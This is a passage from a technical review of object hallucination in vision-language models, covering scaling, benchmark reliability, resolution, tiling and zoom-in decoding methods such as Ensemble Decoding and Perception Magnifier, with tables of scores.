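| InternVL3-14B | 90.2 | 55.1 | 77.3 |
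| InternVL3-38B | 90.6 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 90.3 | 59.1 | 79.2 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 86.8 | 41.0 | 68.4 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 87.2 | 48.6 | 75.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 88.9 | 44.8 | 75.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.7 | 54.5 | 75.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 87.7 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 89.6 | 53.8 | 77.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 90.4 | 59.7 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 90.7 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
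| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | – | 46.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 52.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.8 | 53.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | – | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.2 | 47.2 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.8 | 47.9 | 71.6 |

HallusionBench gives the strongest support for scale. InternVL3's score rises with each increase in model size, by almost 18 points in total, and the two previous generations of InternVL gained 18 and 21 points between their smallest and largest models. Qwen2-VL rose from 41.7% at 2 billion parameters to 58.1% at 72 billion. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because they recur across generations and in independently developed families. *HallusionBench* (2023), which introduced the test, also found less hallucination in models with larger language models, in a range from 0.8 to 13 billion parameters. On MMHal, a set of 96 open-ended questions that GPT-4 marks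 from 0 to 6, InternVL2.5 rose from 2.49 at 1 billion parameters to 3.89 at 78 billion.

Most of this gain is not in object hallucination. A model can score higher on HallusionBench by reasoning better about what is plainly visible, and CRPE tests relations between objects. On POPE, the six sizes of InternVL3 score between 89.6% and 91.1%, with no consistent trend by size.

The flat POPE scores don't show that scale fails either. Wrong labels limit accuracy on the original test to about 90%, and the smallest InternVL3 already scores close to that. It even scores higher than GPT-4o (86.9%), so small differences near the top of this test can't mean much.

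*InternVL3* reports POPE scores of 90.6%, 90.6%, 90.7% and 90.8% for the 8-, 26-, 38- and 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 models. These scores are nearly identical, but when Neuhaus and Hein tested the same four models with corrected labels, the two larger ones accepted far fewer absent objects than the two smaller ones. The two sets of runs probably differed in some way, since Neuhaus and Hein got a lower score for the 38-billion-parameter model even with the original labels. Still, their results with corrected labels are the best evidence that larger models in a current family accept fewer absent objects.

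InternVL3.5 is the exception on the original POPE. Its score rises from 86.8% to 90.7% as the model gets larger, which is too big a gain to be chance. But the 241-billion-parameter model only matches the previous generation's 1-billion-parameter model, at 90.7%. The new training recipe seems to have made the small models worse at this task but barely harmed the large ones. As a partial explanation, *InternVL3.5* says that work on text and reasoning slightly harmed the models' understanding of images. Larger models may have more capacity to learn new skills without losing old ones, though that is only a guess.

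### When the encoder grows too

A larger model in a family may also have a larger vision encoder. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoder for each model tested. InternVL3.5 uses an encoder with about 300 million parameters in its 1B to 14B models and its 30B-A3B model, and one with 5.5 billion in its 38B and 241B-A28B models. Qwen3-VL also switches encoders, but only from 300 million to 400 million parameters.

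InternVL3.5's HallusionBench score rose from 41.0% at 1 billion parameters to 54.5% at 8 billion. These models all use the smaller encoder, so the larger language model probably accounts for most of the gain. The score stayed at about 54% for the 14B and 30B-A3B models, then rose to 59.7% at 38 billion, where the larger encoder is introduced, so either the language model or the encoder could have caused that increase. InternVL3.5 also trains the encoder together with the language model, so the encoder's weights can differ between model sizes even when its type is the same.

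Gemma 3 is a better test because all its sizes use the same encoder, which does not change during training. Going from 12 to 27 billion parameters added 0.6 points on POPE, 0.7 on HallusionBench and 2.5 on CRPE. The first two gains are too small to distinguish from noise. On MME, a broad perception test, Saxena and colleagues measured accuracies of 79.1%, 83.4% and 85.3% for the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

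The MME result counts against a strict version of the perception account, which holds that a larger language model can't get more out of the same image vectors. The result calls for some caution because MME also tests knowledge, for example with questions about celebrities and landmarks. A model may recognize more landmarks because it knows more of them, which has little to do with whether it reports a knife that isn't in the image.

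### When the smaller model wins

Saxena and colleagues were mainly looking for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. They gave 29,386 questions from eight general tests to 19 models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. The tests divide their questions into categories such as counting, jigsaws and organic chemistry. For each category with at least 20 questions, they compared every pair of model sizes within a family. They counted a case of inverse scaling if the smaller model got at least 5 more questions right than the larger one.

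Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Some of the gaps were large. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B solved 84% of the jigsaw questions in the BLINK test, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 60%. The latter is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so it arguably shouldn't count as the larger model. But 193 cases remained after they excluded all mixture-of-experts models.

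Larger models beat smaller ones far more often than the reverse. In 5,000 comparisons, the larger model was ahead by at least 5 questions. After correction for the number of comparisons, 2,478 wins for a larger model remained statistically significant, against 16 for a smaller one. Total scores also mostly rise with size. For example, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on MME rose from 82.5% at 2 billion parameters to 91.6% at 235 billion. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each family with at least three sizes, they found 9 cases of the smaller model winning in 666 comparisons.

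The study measures performance on general visual questions, so the 375 cases don't show that larger models invent more objects. Most of the cases involve skills such as matching several views of a scene or solving university-level problems. Others are errors about objects that are in the picture. In one, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B called a red traffic light yellow, while the 2-billion-parameter model got it right.

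Two categories come closer to object hallucination. One is MME's set of existence questions, which ask whether a named object is in the image. The four families provide 47 pairs of sizes, and none showed inverse scaling on these questions. Of the 35 cases of inverse scaling on MME, 21 concern the type of scene, and most of the others concern landmarks, celebrities and works of art.

This is mildly reassuring, but the existence set has only 60 questions, so a smaller model would have to be ahead by more than 8 percentage points to count. There was also little room for differences, since Zhai and colleagues had already measured 180 out of 200 for LLaVA-13B in 2023, compared with 150 for LLaVA-7B. The lack of such cases rules out a large reversal, but it doesn't show that newer models keep improving with size.

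The other relevant category is MMT-Bench's 80-question "hallucination" set, which produced one case in 47 comparisons. In that case, InternVL3.5-4B got 8 questions right that InternVL3.5-8B got wrong, and the reverse happened 3 times. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the smaller one would occur about 11% of the time, so one case in 47 is no sign of a problem.

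### Interviews instead of single questions

All of these tests stop after one short answer. Li, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o question each model about an image over many turns, a method they call CEDI (*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, 2026).

It starts from a scene graph, which is a structured description of an image. Each object is a point in the graph with attributes such as colour, and links between points stand for relations such as "on" or "holding". GPT-4o, the examiner, invents a situation in which someone might need help with the scene, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. It then selects the objects that matter for that goal and moves through them, choosing among four types of question:

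- A regular question asks about something that is in the scene.
- A follow-up question returns to an earlier answer, for instance by asking the model to double-check it.
- An adversarial question asks whether a plausible but absent object, attribute or relation is there.
- An unanswerable question takes something false for granted. In one interview, the examiner asked about the colour of a cat on a desk. There was no cat, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that it was black.

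The examiner picks each question based on the conversation so far, and the model under test also sees its own previous answers. With this history, the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from about 26% to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation, then levelled off. When the model received each question without the history, the share stayed between 21% and 25% after the opening turns. Similarly, one invented object in a caption can lead to another.

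Li and colleagues also paid people to mark errors in the transcripts. For InternVL3-8B, the annotators marked 6.8 errors per interview and 1.4 per brief caption. Most of that difference is because interviews are longer. Per 1,000 characters, the rate rose from 2.2 in captions to 2.7 in interviews, while for LLaVA-1.5-7B it rose from 2.8 to 4.8. Invented objects made up 62% of the marked errors, and most of the rest were wrong attributes and relations.

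Yes/no questions seem to miss some of these errors. Li and colleagues turned the interviews into yes/no questions and asked the same models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 66.9% of them correctly, but was right on only 58.4% of the same points in conversation. InternVL3-8B was right on 61.7% of the questions and 58.5% of the points in conversation.

### How far to trust the scene-graph score

To score an interview automatically, a language model turns the answers into a second scene graph. The score, called graph edit distance, is the lowest total cost of the changes that would turn this graph into the annotated one:

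$$\text{GED} = \min_{\text{edit sequences}} \ \sum_{\text{edits } e} c(e)$$

Here $c(e)$ is the cost of adding, deleting or replacing one element. Deletions correspond to hallucinations and additions to omissions, so the score combines both. A lower score is better. Because the score is a total, a model that writes more can score worse even if its error rate is the same.

Li and colleagues compared a version of the score that leaves out omissions with human error counts on 50 images for each of four models. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.33, so the score accounts for only about 5% to 11% of the variation in the human counts. With 50 images, a correlation of 0.22 isn't distinguishable from zero. CHAIR-i did worse, with correlations from −0.32 to 0.04, in part because it ignores attributes and relations.

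The main source of error is more likely to be gaps in the image annotations than the step that turns text into a graph. If nobody labelled something in the image, a correct statement about it looks like a hallucination. In a manual check, the text-to-graph step found 88% of the correct elements, and 91% of its output was correct.

The table gives results for seven models on images from three collections: COCO, Visual Genome and ADE20K, which has especially crowded scenes. Coverage is in percent.

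| Model | GED, COCO | GED, Visual Genome | GED, ADE20K | Coverage, COCO | Coverage, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 34.6 | 28.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 69.0 | 85.1 | 121.6 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 78.6 | 92.6 | 108.3 | 23.3 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.6 | 110.1 | 107.9 | 37.0 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.1 | 116.3 | 126.4 | 29.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130.8 | 151.6 | 177.9 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
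| Gemma 3 12B | 144.3 | 161.9 | 207.3 | 31.0 | 18.3 |

GPT-4o has the best score on all three collections. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and much newer OpenAI model, has worse scores but slightly higher coverage. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so the difference can't be attributed to scale. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it was both the examiner and one of the models tested.

In other rows, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, comes out well ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, which are about two years newer. It would be surprising if it were really more reliable. Its lead is plausibly due to its shorter answers, which receive fewer edits.

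### Do larger models just say more?

Li and colleagues used 200 images to compare sizes within three model families. LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (1 to 26 billion) hallucinated about as much or slightly less as they grew. Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion) got substantially worse at larger sizes, and the 32-billion-parameter model had the highest graph edit distance and the highest CHAIR-i. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may describe more of the scene without becoming more faithful to it.

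If that were the full explanation, the total number of errors would rise and the share of mentions that are wrong would stay about the same. But CHAIR-i measures that share, and it also peaked at 32 billion parameters. Longer captions could still explain the peak, because Geigle and colleagues found that CHAIR-i itself rises with caption length. A model that writes longer captions could therefore have a higher CHAIR-i even if it recognized any given object just as well as other models.

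Rich description can't explain every bad score, though. Gemma 3 12B had the worst graph edit distance on ADE20K and also the lowest coverage, at 18.3%. Its descriptions either contained many errors or used words that the scoring didn't match to the labels.

Something other than size probably explains the peak at 32 billion parameters, because the 72-billion-parameter model did better. Scores in *InternVL3.5* suggest that Qwen2.5-VL-32B was trained differently from the other Qwen2.5-VL models. On ChartQA, which asks for short answers about charts, it scored 64.9%, far below the 7-billion-parameter model (87.3%) and the 72-billion-parameter one (89.5%). Yet on WildVision, which compares models' free-form replies, its win rate of 85.2% was the highest of any model in the report. It seems to have been tuned to write full, appealing answers, which would also contain more statements for CEDI to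 mark as wrong.

On short-answer tests, Qwen2.5-VL did not get worse with size. Its HallusionBench score rose with each increase in size, and its POPE score was 86.4% at 7 billion parameters and 86.8% at 32 billion. The decline appears only on tests that leave the length of the answer up to the model, and only in automatic scores that agree poorly with human judgement. Having people count the hallucinated objects per 1,000 characters at all four sizes would show whether the larger models are less accurate or just write longer answers.

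## Does a higher-resolution or tiled image reduce it?

Higher resolution reduces object hallucination when the starting resolution is low. In a 2023 experiment, raising it from 112 to 336 pixels lowered the share of invented objects in captions from 21.7% to 16.0%. The measured gains beyond 336 pixels are smaller. On yes/no questions, higher resolution mostly helps models find small objects that are in the image, and has much less effect on how often they say an absent object is present.

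### Captions more detailed than the image

The usual explanation for why higher resolution helps starts with the training data. A text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's detailed training captions without access to the photographs. It used COCO's short captions and its list of labelled objects and their positions, with instructions to include those objects. COCO's annotators had labelled the full-size photographs, but the original LLaVA received them shrunk to 224 pixels. At that size, an object 32 pixels wide in a 640-pixel photograph is only 11 pixels wide, less than one patch.

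Zhai and colleagues found no invented objects in these captions, though they had suspected GPT-4 of adding some. The problem came from the labels, which include objects that even people struggle to spot. In one photograph, the remote controls near a wall are too small to identify. Another has passengers behind a train window, and a third shows little more than the hands of one diner at a table. The captions were correct, but they named objects that the encoder probably could not detect.

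Training on such captions teaches the model how often people mention an object rather than how to tell whether it is there. Suppose that 30% of the training captions for dinner tables mention a fork, and that at 224 pixels the encoder's output is the same with or without one. The model then minimises its loss by giving "fork" a probability of 30% at that point in the caption for every dinner table, so it will name some forks that aren't there. With an image sharp enough to show the fork, the best prediction would be close to 100% for tables that have one and close to 0% for the rest.

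Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation for LLaVA-1.5. They found that raising the resolution to 448 pixels significantly reduced hallucination, though they give no figures. This suggested to them that a few errors in the training captions do little harm. They think a model learns to hallucinate when too many captions contain details too fine to make out at its resolution.

If this is right, more captions of the same kind should not help, and they didn't in Zhai and colleagues' experiments. When they increased LLaVA-7B's instruction data from 80,000 to 158,000 examples, its CHAIR-i on CCEval rose from 19.7% to 25.3%, a difference of almost three standard errors, while coverage hardly changed. With SVIT's 2.4 million examples, CHAIR-i was still higher than with 80,000, and the model said that about 96% of the absent objects were present even in POPE's random set.

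These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Too few "no" answers in the training data could equally have caused the POPE result. The captions also grew from 92 to 110 words between the two smaller datasets, although the number of objects they named stayed at about nine.

### Marking the guesses

Zhai and colleagues distinguish between contextual knowledge, which links a word to something in the image, and parametric knowledge, essentially the language prior, which links the word to other words through associations stored in the model's parameters.

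To test the distinction, they ran RAM, a separate recognition model, on the training images and noted which labelled objects it missed. They put brackets around those objects in LLaVA's training captions and trained LLaVA on the result. LLaVA then put brackets around some objects in its own captions of new images. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| LLaVA-7B on CCEval | Objects per caption | Share invented | Invented objects per caption |
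|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.3 | 25.3% | 2.4 |
| Bracket training, objects outside brackets | 7.6 | 17.1% | 1.3 |
| Bracket training, objects inside brackets | 1.7 | 63.9% | 1.1 |

Almost two-thirds of the bracketed objects were invented. Each caption still contained an average of 2.4 invented objects, as before, but the model had bracketed nearly half of them. The language model evidently has some internal signal of which objects lack visual support. Yet 17.1% of the objects outside the brackets were also wrong, so either the signal is weak or many inventions are unrelated to objects that are hard to see.

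Zhai and colleagues then added a single layer near the output of LLaVA-7B and trained it on two sets of captions. One set named only objects that RAM had detected, and the other also named objects RAM had missed. A control value from −1 to +1 moves the model between the two styles. At −1, CHAIR-i was 20.9%, compared with 26.6% at +1 and 25.3% for the ordinary model, and coverage was about the same as in the ordinary model. Changing the training captions can therefore remove some invented objects with the same encoder and images, though the model at −1 also named about one fewer object per caption.

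### More pixels for the same kind of model

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* gave an early sign that finer visual detail helps. It compared two CLIP encoders of nearly equal size (84 and 82 million parameters), each paired with the same text model. One encoder cuts a 224-pixel image into 32-pixel patches, which gives 49 vectors, and the other cuts it into 16-pixel patches, which gives 196. The smaller patches lowered CHAIR-s from 17.9% to 14.7% on COCO, and from 46.8% to 42.3% on photographs of objects that COCO lacks. The COCO test has 5,000 images, so the COCO difference is more than four standard errors.

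Zhai and colleagues varied the resolution in LLaVA, with two sizes of language model. For the 112-pixel condition, they shrank each image to 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224, so the encoder received an image of the usual size with less detail. For the "sliding window", they padded the image to 672 by 672 pixels, cut it into nine squares of 224 pixels, encoded each square in turn and joined the results. The table gives the CCEval scores in percent. The token counts follow from CLIP's 14-pixel patches.

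| Language model | Image input | Visual tokens | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 112 pixels, enlarged to 224 | 256 | 79 | 21.7 | 32.0 |
| 13B | 224 pixels | 256 | 74 | 19.3 | 32.8 |
| 13B | 336 pixels | 576 | 64 | 16.0 | 33.4 |
| 7B | 224 pixels (doubtful) | 256 | 79 | 21.7 | 32.0 |
| 7B | 336 pixels | 576 | 79 | 18.9 | 36.0 |
| 7B | Sliding window, nine squares | 2,304 | 72 | 18.7 | 36.9 |

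The 13B series is the best evidence in this early work that higher resolution reduces hallucination. CHAIR-i fell by 5.7 points from the lowest resolution to the highest, which is about three standard errors if each object mention is an independent trial. Coverage rose slightly and caption length stayed about the same, so the drop didn't come from naming fewer objects.

The individual steps are less certain. Going from 112 to 224 pixels is the cleanest comparison because it changes only the amount of detail, but the fall of 2.4 points is only 1.3 standard errors. Going from 224 to 336 pixels also changes the version of CLIP and more than doubles the number of tokens.

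The 224-pixel row of the 7B series is identical to the 112-pixel row of the 13B series, including the average caption length of 110.36 words. Two different language models are unlikely to produce the same results on every measure, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. The error is more likely in the 7B row, because Zhai and colleagues elsewhere report a CHAIR-s of 82% and a CHAIR-i of 25.3% for LLaVA-7B at 224 pixels. The sliding window lowered CHAIR-i by either 3.0 or 6.6 points, depending on which baseline is right. A 3.0-point drop would be within sampling error.

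In the 7B series, the comparison between the sliding window and the 336-pixel image doesn't depend on the doubtful row. The sliding window passes four times as many tokens, but its CHAIR-i is almost the same (18.7% against 18.9%). Its CHAIR-s is lower (72% against 79%), but the difference is well within the error for 100 captions.

### Small objects

If lack of detail causes hallucination, errors should concentrate on small objects. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Visual Detail Hallucinations of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this on 11 models with COCO images. They counted an object as small if its largest bounding box in the image covered less than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32). They wrote 3,000 yes/no questions about the existence of small objects and 3,000 about "regular" objects, which were not filtered by size. Half of the questions in each set concern absent objects,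 as in POPE.

Every model was less accurate on small objects, scoring between 66% and 81% on the small set and between 86% and 90% on the regular one. Accuracy on regular objects poorly predicted accuracy on small ones. CogVLM2, an open model with 19 billion parameters, tied for the best accuracy on regular objects (90.1%) but had the lowest on small ones (65.7%).

Accuracy doesn't show which kind of error increased, so the next table separates the kinds of error for six of the models, in percent. The last two columns are calculated with the formula for absent objects used with POPE. An absent object has no size, so "small" there refers to kinds of object that were small in other images.

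| Model | Present objects accepted, small | Present objects accepted, regular | Absent objects accepted, small | Absent objects accepted, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.8 | 92.7 | 24.4 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 92.0 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| CogVLM2-19B | 33.5 | 84.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.1 | 87.8 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Eagle-X5-13B | 84.3 | 96.3 | 22.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3 | 89.8 | 19.1 | 11.4 |

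Small objects mainly lead to omissions, since a model without clear evidence of one usually answers "no". All 11 models accepted present objects less often when they were small, by 12 to 51 percentage points. Eight models also accepted absent objects 1.5 to 8 points more often, while the other three did so slightly less often. GPT-4o had one of the largest increases in false acceptances, from 11.4% to 19.1%, so small objects do cause some hallucination in the strict sense of reporting objects that aren't there.

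This may explain why resolution appears to matter more in captions than in yes/no answers. When a model lacks visual evidence of an object, it can answer "no" to a question about it, but in a detailed caption it has to write something, and an object typical of the scene is an easy choice.

Sun and colleagues also doubled the width and height of each image before giving it to three of the models. Enlarging an image spreads each object over more patches, although it adds no information. A 32-by-32-pixel object covers about five patches of 14 by 14 pixels before doubling and about 21 after. Enlarging helps only if the model accepts images of any size.

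Qwen2-VL's accuracy on small objects rose from 72.3% to 75.1% at higher resolution, entirely because it found more of the objects that were there (55.6%, up from 49.1%). The share of absent objects it said were present rose slightly, from 4.5% to 5.4%. Sun and colleagues then tried 16 image scales, from half size to double size. Accuracy on small objects rose steadily with scale, while accuracy on regular ones stayed flat. Accuracy also improved on questions about the relative position of two objects, but showed no trend on questions about colour.

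A hallucination rate can be misleading by itself, as the result for LLaVA-1.5 shows. The model shrinks every image to 336 pixels, so enlarging the photograph first gives the encoder no extra detail and, according to Sun and colleagues, slightly degrades the picture. Yet the share of absent small objects that the model said were present fell from 24.4% to 16.3%. This happened because the model had become more inclined to answer "no". The share of present small objects that it said were present fell even more, from 71.8% to 60.7%, and accuracy dropped by 1.5 points.

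The result was similar for Eagle-X5, which combines five vision encoders, some of which can process larger images. Doubling the image size lowered false acceptances of small objects by 3.6 points and correct acceptances by 3.0, so accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

Eagle-X5 had the best accuracy on small objects of all 11 models, 81.0%, which Sun and colleagues credit to its mix of encoders. When they masked the output of all but one encoder, accuracy was 79.1% with ConvNeXt alone, 57.8% with CLIP alone and about 50% (chance) with SAM alone. This doesn't show that ConvNeXt is a better encoder in general, because Eagle-X5 had learned to rely on ConvNeXt and use the others as supplements. A model trained with CLIP alone, such as LLaVA-1.5, does much better than 57.8%.

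Two other remedies did not substitute for higher resolution. Drawing a grid of dots on the image as reference points lowered accuracy on small objects in all three models, probably because the dots covered some of the objects. Asking models to locate objects before answering helped mainly with questions about position. In one case, a model found a tiny phone by first locating the person holding it. This kind of inference from context was correct here, but it can also make a model report a nonexistent fork on a dinner table.

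Sun and colleagues checked whether LLaVA-1.5's training data lacked small objects. They extracted the objects named in its training texts and used a detector to measure their size in the images. Small objects were common, so the researchers concluded that a shortage of examples isn't the main cause. The finding also supports Zhai and colleagues' explanation, which requires training texts to name many objects that are hard to make out at the model's resolution.

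### Blur and clutter

In ordinary photographs, a small object usually sits among many others, so the effects of low resolution and distraction are hard to tell apart. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Keep an Eye on What I Ask?*, varied the two separately. They arranged photographs of single objects in grids from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8, making 100 images for each grid size. They asked LLaVA-1.5 about one of the objects, for example whether there was a donut. In one variation, they blanked out a quarter of the image that did not contain that object. In another, they lowered the resolution of every object but kept the number of objects the same.

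They measured attention, the weight the language model gives to each visual token as it produces its answer. They checked whether the grid cell with the highest average attention contained the object in question. This happened more often when they blanked out other objects and less often when they lowered the resolution. Both effects grew with the number of objects.

So blur and clutter each make it harder for the model to pick out the right part of an image. But the experiment didn't count wrong answers, and every question had to be about an object that was present. It therefore gives little evidence about how attention behaves when the object is absent, which is the case that matters for hallucination.

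### How tiling works

LLaVA-1.5-HD, the high-resolution version of LLaVA-1.5, cuts large images into tiles to suit a version of CLIP made for 224-pixel images. For a square image at 448 pixels, Liu and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The program chooses a grid from a fixed set of shapes with up to six tiles. It looks for the shape that keeps the most detail without adding needless pixels, and pads the image to fit.
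2. It cuts the image into four tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder processes each tile separately and produces 16 × 16 = 256 vectors for it.
3. The program puts the vectors back in their original positions, which gives one map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 vectors. It drops any that cover only padding.
4. It adds a marker to the end of each of the 32 rows so that the language model can tell the shape of the image.
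5. It shrinks the whole image to a 224-pixel thumbnail, encodes that too, and adds the resulting 256 vectors.

The total is

$$4 \times 256 + 32 + 256 = 1{,}312$$

tokens, compared with 576 for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5. With 336-pixel tiles, four tiles and a thumbnail give 5 × 576 = 2,880 tokens before any row markers.

Tiling reduces computation in the encoder. Comparing every patch with every other takes about 262,000 comparisons per layer for four separate tiles (4 × 256²) and about 1.05 million for a single 448-pixel image (1,024²). Tiling doesn't reduce the language model's computation in this way, because the model has to process the whole sequence.

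The drawback of this saving is that patches in different tiles cannot exchange information in the encoder. If a tile border runs through a dog, one tile may contain its head and another its tail. The language model then has to connect the two parts, and if it fails, it may count two dogs or recognize none. The thumbnail is meant to prevent this by showing the whole dog. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, adding the thumbnail to the tiles raised the MME score from 1,425.8 to 1,497.5.

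Cho and colleagues' results suggest that borders between image pieces cause errors. Their method runs LLaVA-1.5 on the whole image and four overlapping pieces of it. When the pieces did not overlap, accuracy on POPE's random set fell from 89.6% to 86.3%. The method also did badly on counting questions, and they attribute this to objects being split between pieces.

### Hallucination with and without tiles

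Liu and colleagues' comparison shows that tiling has almost no effect on POPE. With tiles, the F1 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 went from 87.1% to 87.5% on the random set, from 86.2% to 86.4% on the popular set and from 84.5% to 85.0% on the adversarial set. Gains of 0.2 to 0.5 points are too small to distinguish from noise. These results give little support to their observation about detailed descriptions, but they don't contradict it, since Zhai and colleagues had shown that the two kinds of test agree poorly.

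Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish (2025), in *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning*, tested this more directly. They set out to reproduce Monkey, a 2023 model that popularized tiling, using the LLaVA design with a small SigLIP encoder and a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained five versions that differed only in how they divided the image. The POPE score is the average F1 over the benchmark's three sets. LLaVA-Bench scores open-ended answers, and TextVQA consists of questions about text in photographs.

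| Image input | POPE F1 | LLaVA-Bench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 78.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 |
| 2 × 2 tiles | 81.9 | 28.6 | 39.8 |
| 2 × 2 tiles and thumbnail | 81.5 | 30.6 | 50.0 |
| 3 × 3 tiles | 33.0 | 16.7 | 36.3 |
| 3 × 3 tiles and thumbnail | 77.0 | 29.8 | 49.6 |

Splitting the image into four tiles raised F1 by about 3 points, with or without a thumbnail. Nine tiles lowered F1 slightly with a thumbnail and sharply without one. Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues take the gain from four tiles as a sign that sharper local detail reduces hallucination, but F1 can rise either because the model accepted fewer absent objects or because it found more present ones.

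The score fell to 33.0%, whereas always answering "yes" would give 66.7%, so the model must have failed to confirm most of the objects that were there. It accepted only about 20% to 25% of the objects present, unless its "yes" answers were less accurate than chance. Cutting the image into nine pieces with no overview mainly caused omissions, and possibly unusable answers.

The LLaVA-Bench column shows the risk of relying on yes/no tests. The versions with the best POPE scores gave open-ended answers that scored about half as high as the baseline's. Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues attribute the drop to the fragmented image. They did not count invented objects in those answers, so it is unclear from these scores whether tiling made the descriptions less truthful or just less coherent.

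Tiling does not always lead to poor answers. LLaVA-1.5-HD scored about the same as the untiled model on open-ended questions (72.0 against 72.5 on a version of LLaVA-Bench) and slightly better on TextVQA (62.5% against 61.3%). One difference is that LLaVA-1.5-HD puts the vectors back into a single map with row markers, while the Monkey reproduction joined the tiles end to end. The reproduction was also a weaker set-up overall, with a much smaller encoder and an untiled POPE score of 78.6%, well below LLaVA-1.5's.

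Tiling modestly increased the energy used in the main training stage, from 50.8 kilowatt-hours for the whole image to 59.1 for four tiles with a thumbnail and 63.4 for nine tiles with a thumbnail.

### Zooming in at answer time

A program can enlarge the part of the image that matters for the current question or word, instead of encoding the whole image at higher resolution. This needs no new training, and the encoder can keep its usual image size.

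Cho and colleagues' method, Ensemble Decoding, is one way to do it. LLaVA-1.5 processes the whole image and each of the four pieces separately. The method then combines the five scores for every possible next word $w$:

$$s(w) = (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{whole}}(w) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{4} f_k\, s_k(w)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score based on piece $k$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The weights $f_k$ add up to 1 and depend on how much attention the model gives to each part of the whole image at that moment. They matter because a piece without the object pushes the model toward answering "no". With equal weights, accuracy on POPE's random set was 83.6% instead of 89.6%.

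On captions of about 100 words, the method lowered CHAIR-s from 51.0% to 43.0% and CHAIR-i from 15.2% to 14.0%, while coverage rose from 75.2% to 82.5%. It took 16.4 seconds per image instead of 5.3. A faster version, which uses only the piece with the most attention, had a CHAIR-i of 13.1% but coverage of 74.0%. The extra pieces therefore seem to help the model mention more of the objects in the image, with little effect on how reliable each mention is.

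Average accuracy on POPE rose from 79.8% to 86.3%, but the real gain is probably smaller because the baseline picked its words at random in proportion to their probability, which adds errors. Mao, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Through the Magnifying Glass*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with the usual method of always taking the most probable word, and its average accuracy was already 84.6%. Scores from different papers don't compare exactly, but much of the 6.5-point gain may come from removing the baseline's random word choice.

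Mao and colleagues' own method, Perception Magnifier, distorts the image like a magnifying glass. It works as follows for each word of the answer:

1. The program finds the visual tokens that receive the most attention in the middle and later layers of the language model.
2. It hides those tokens and runs the model again to find other relevant regions. It repeats this until little attention to the image remains, or until it reaches a fixed limit.
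3. It turns the results into a smooth map of importance and resamples the original photograph, enlarging the important regions and compressing the rest.
4. The model produces the next word from the distorted image.

The encoder still receives 336 by 336 pixels and produces 576 tokens, but more of them now cover the relevant object. In one example, the model had mistaken something behind a door window for a tree. With that area enlarged, it correctly said there was no tree. In another, it had missed a chair but found it after magnification.

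Average POPE accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.7%. Cropping the relevant region and adding it as a second image gave 86.1% or 86.2%, depending on the version, but lowered the MME position score from 128.3 to 105.0 or 96.7. A crop removes the surroundings that questions about position depend on. Magnification raised the position score to 138.3.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from resolution, because Mao and colleagues got similar POPE scores with methods that enlarge nothing. One greys out the less relevant parts of the image and reached 86.4%. Another reduces the influence of words the model would be likely to produce even without an image, and reached 86.3%. POPE's three collections contain 27,000 questions, so the standard error of each average is about 0.2 points, and magnification has no clear advantage over either method. Magnification did stand out on MME's counting questions,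 scoring 175.0 points against 143.3 for the plain model.

### Where the gains level off

More visual tokens do not steadily improve results, even on general tests. In *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) adapted LLaVA-1.5-7B to five resolutions and tested each on eight tasks, none of which measures hallucination. The table shows accuracy on four of these tasks. VizWiz consists of questions from visually impaired people about their own photographs, GQA tests reasoning about scenes, and MMBench is a broad multiple-choice test.

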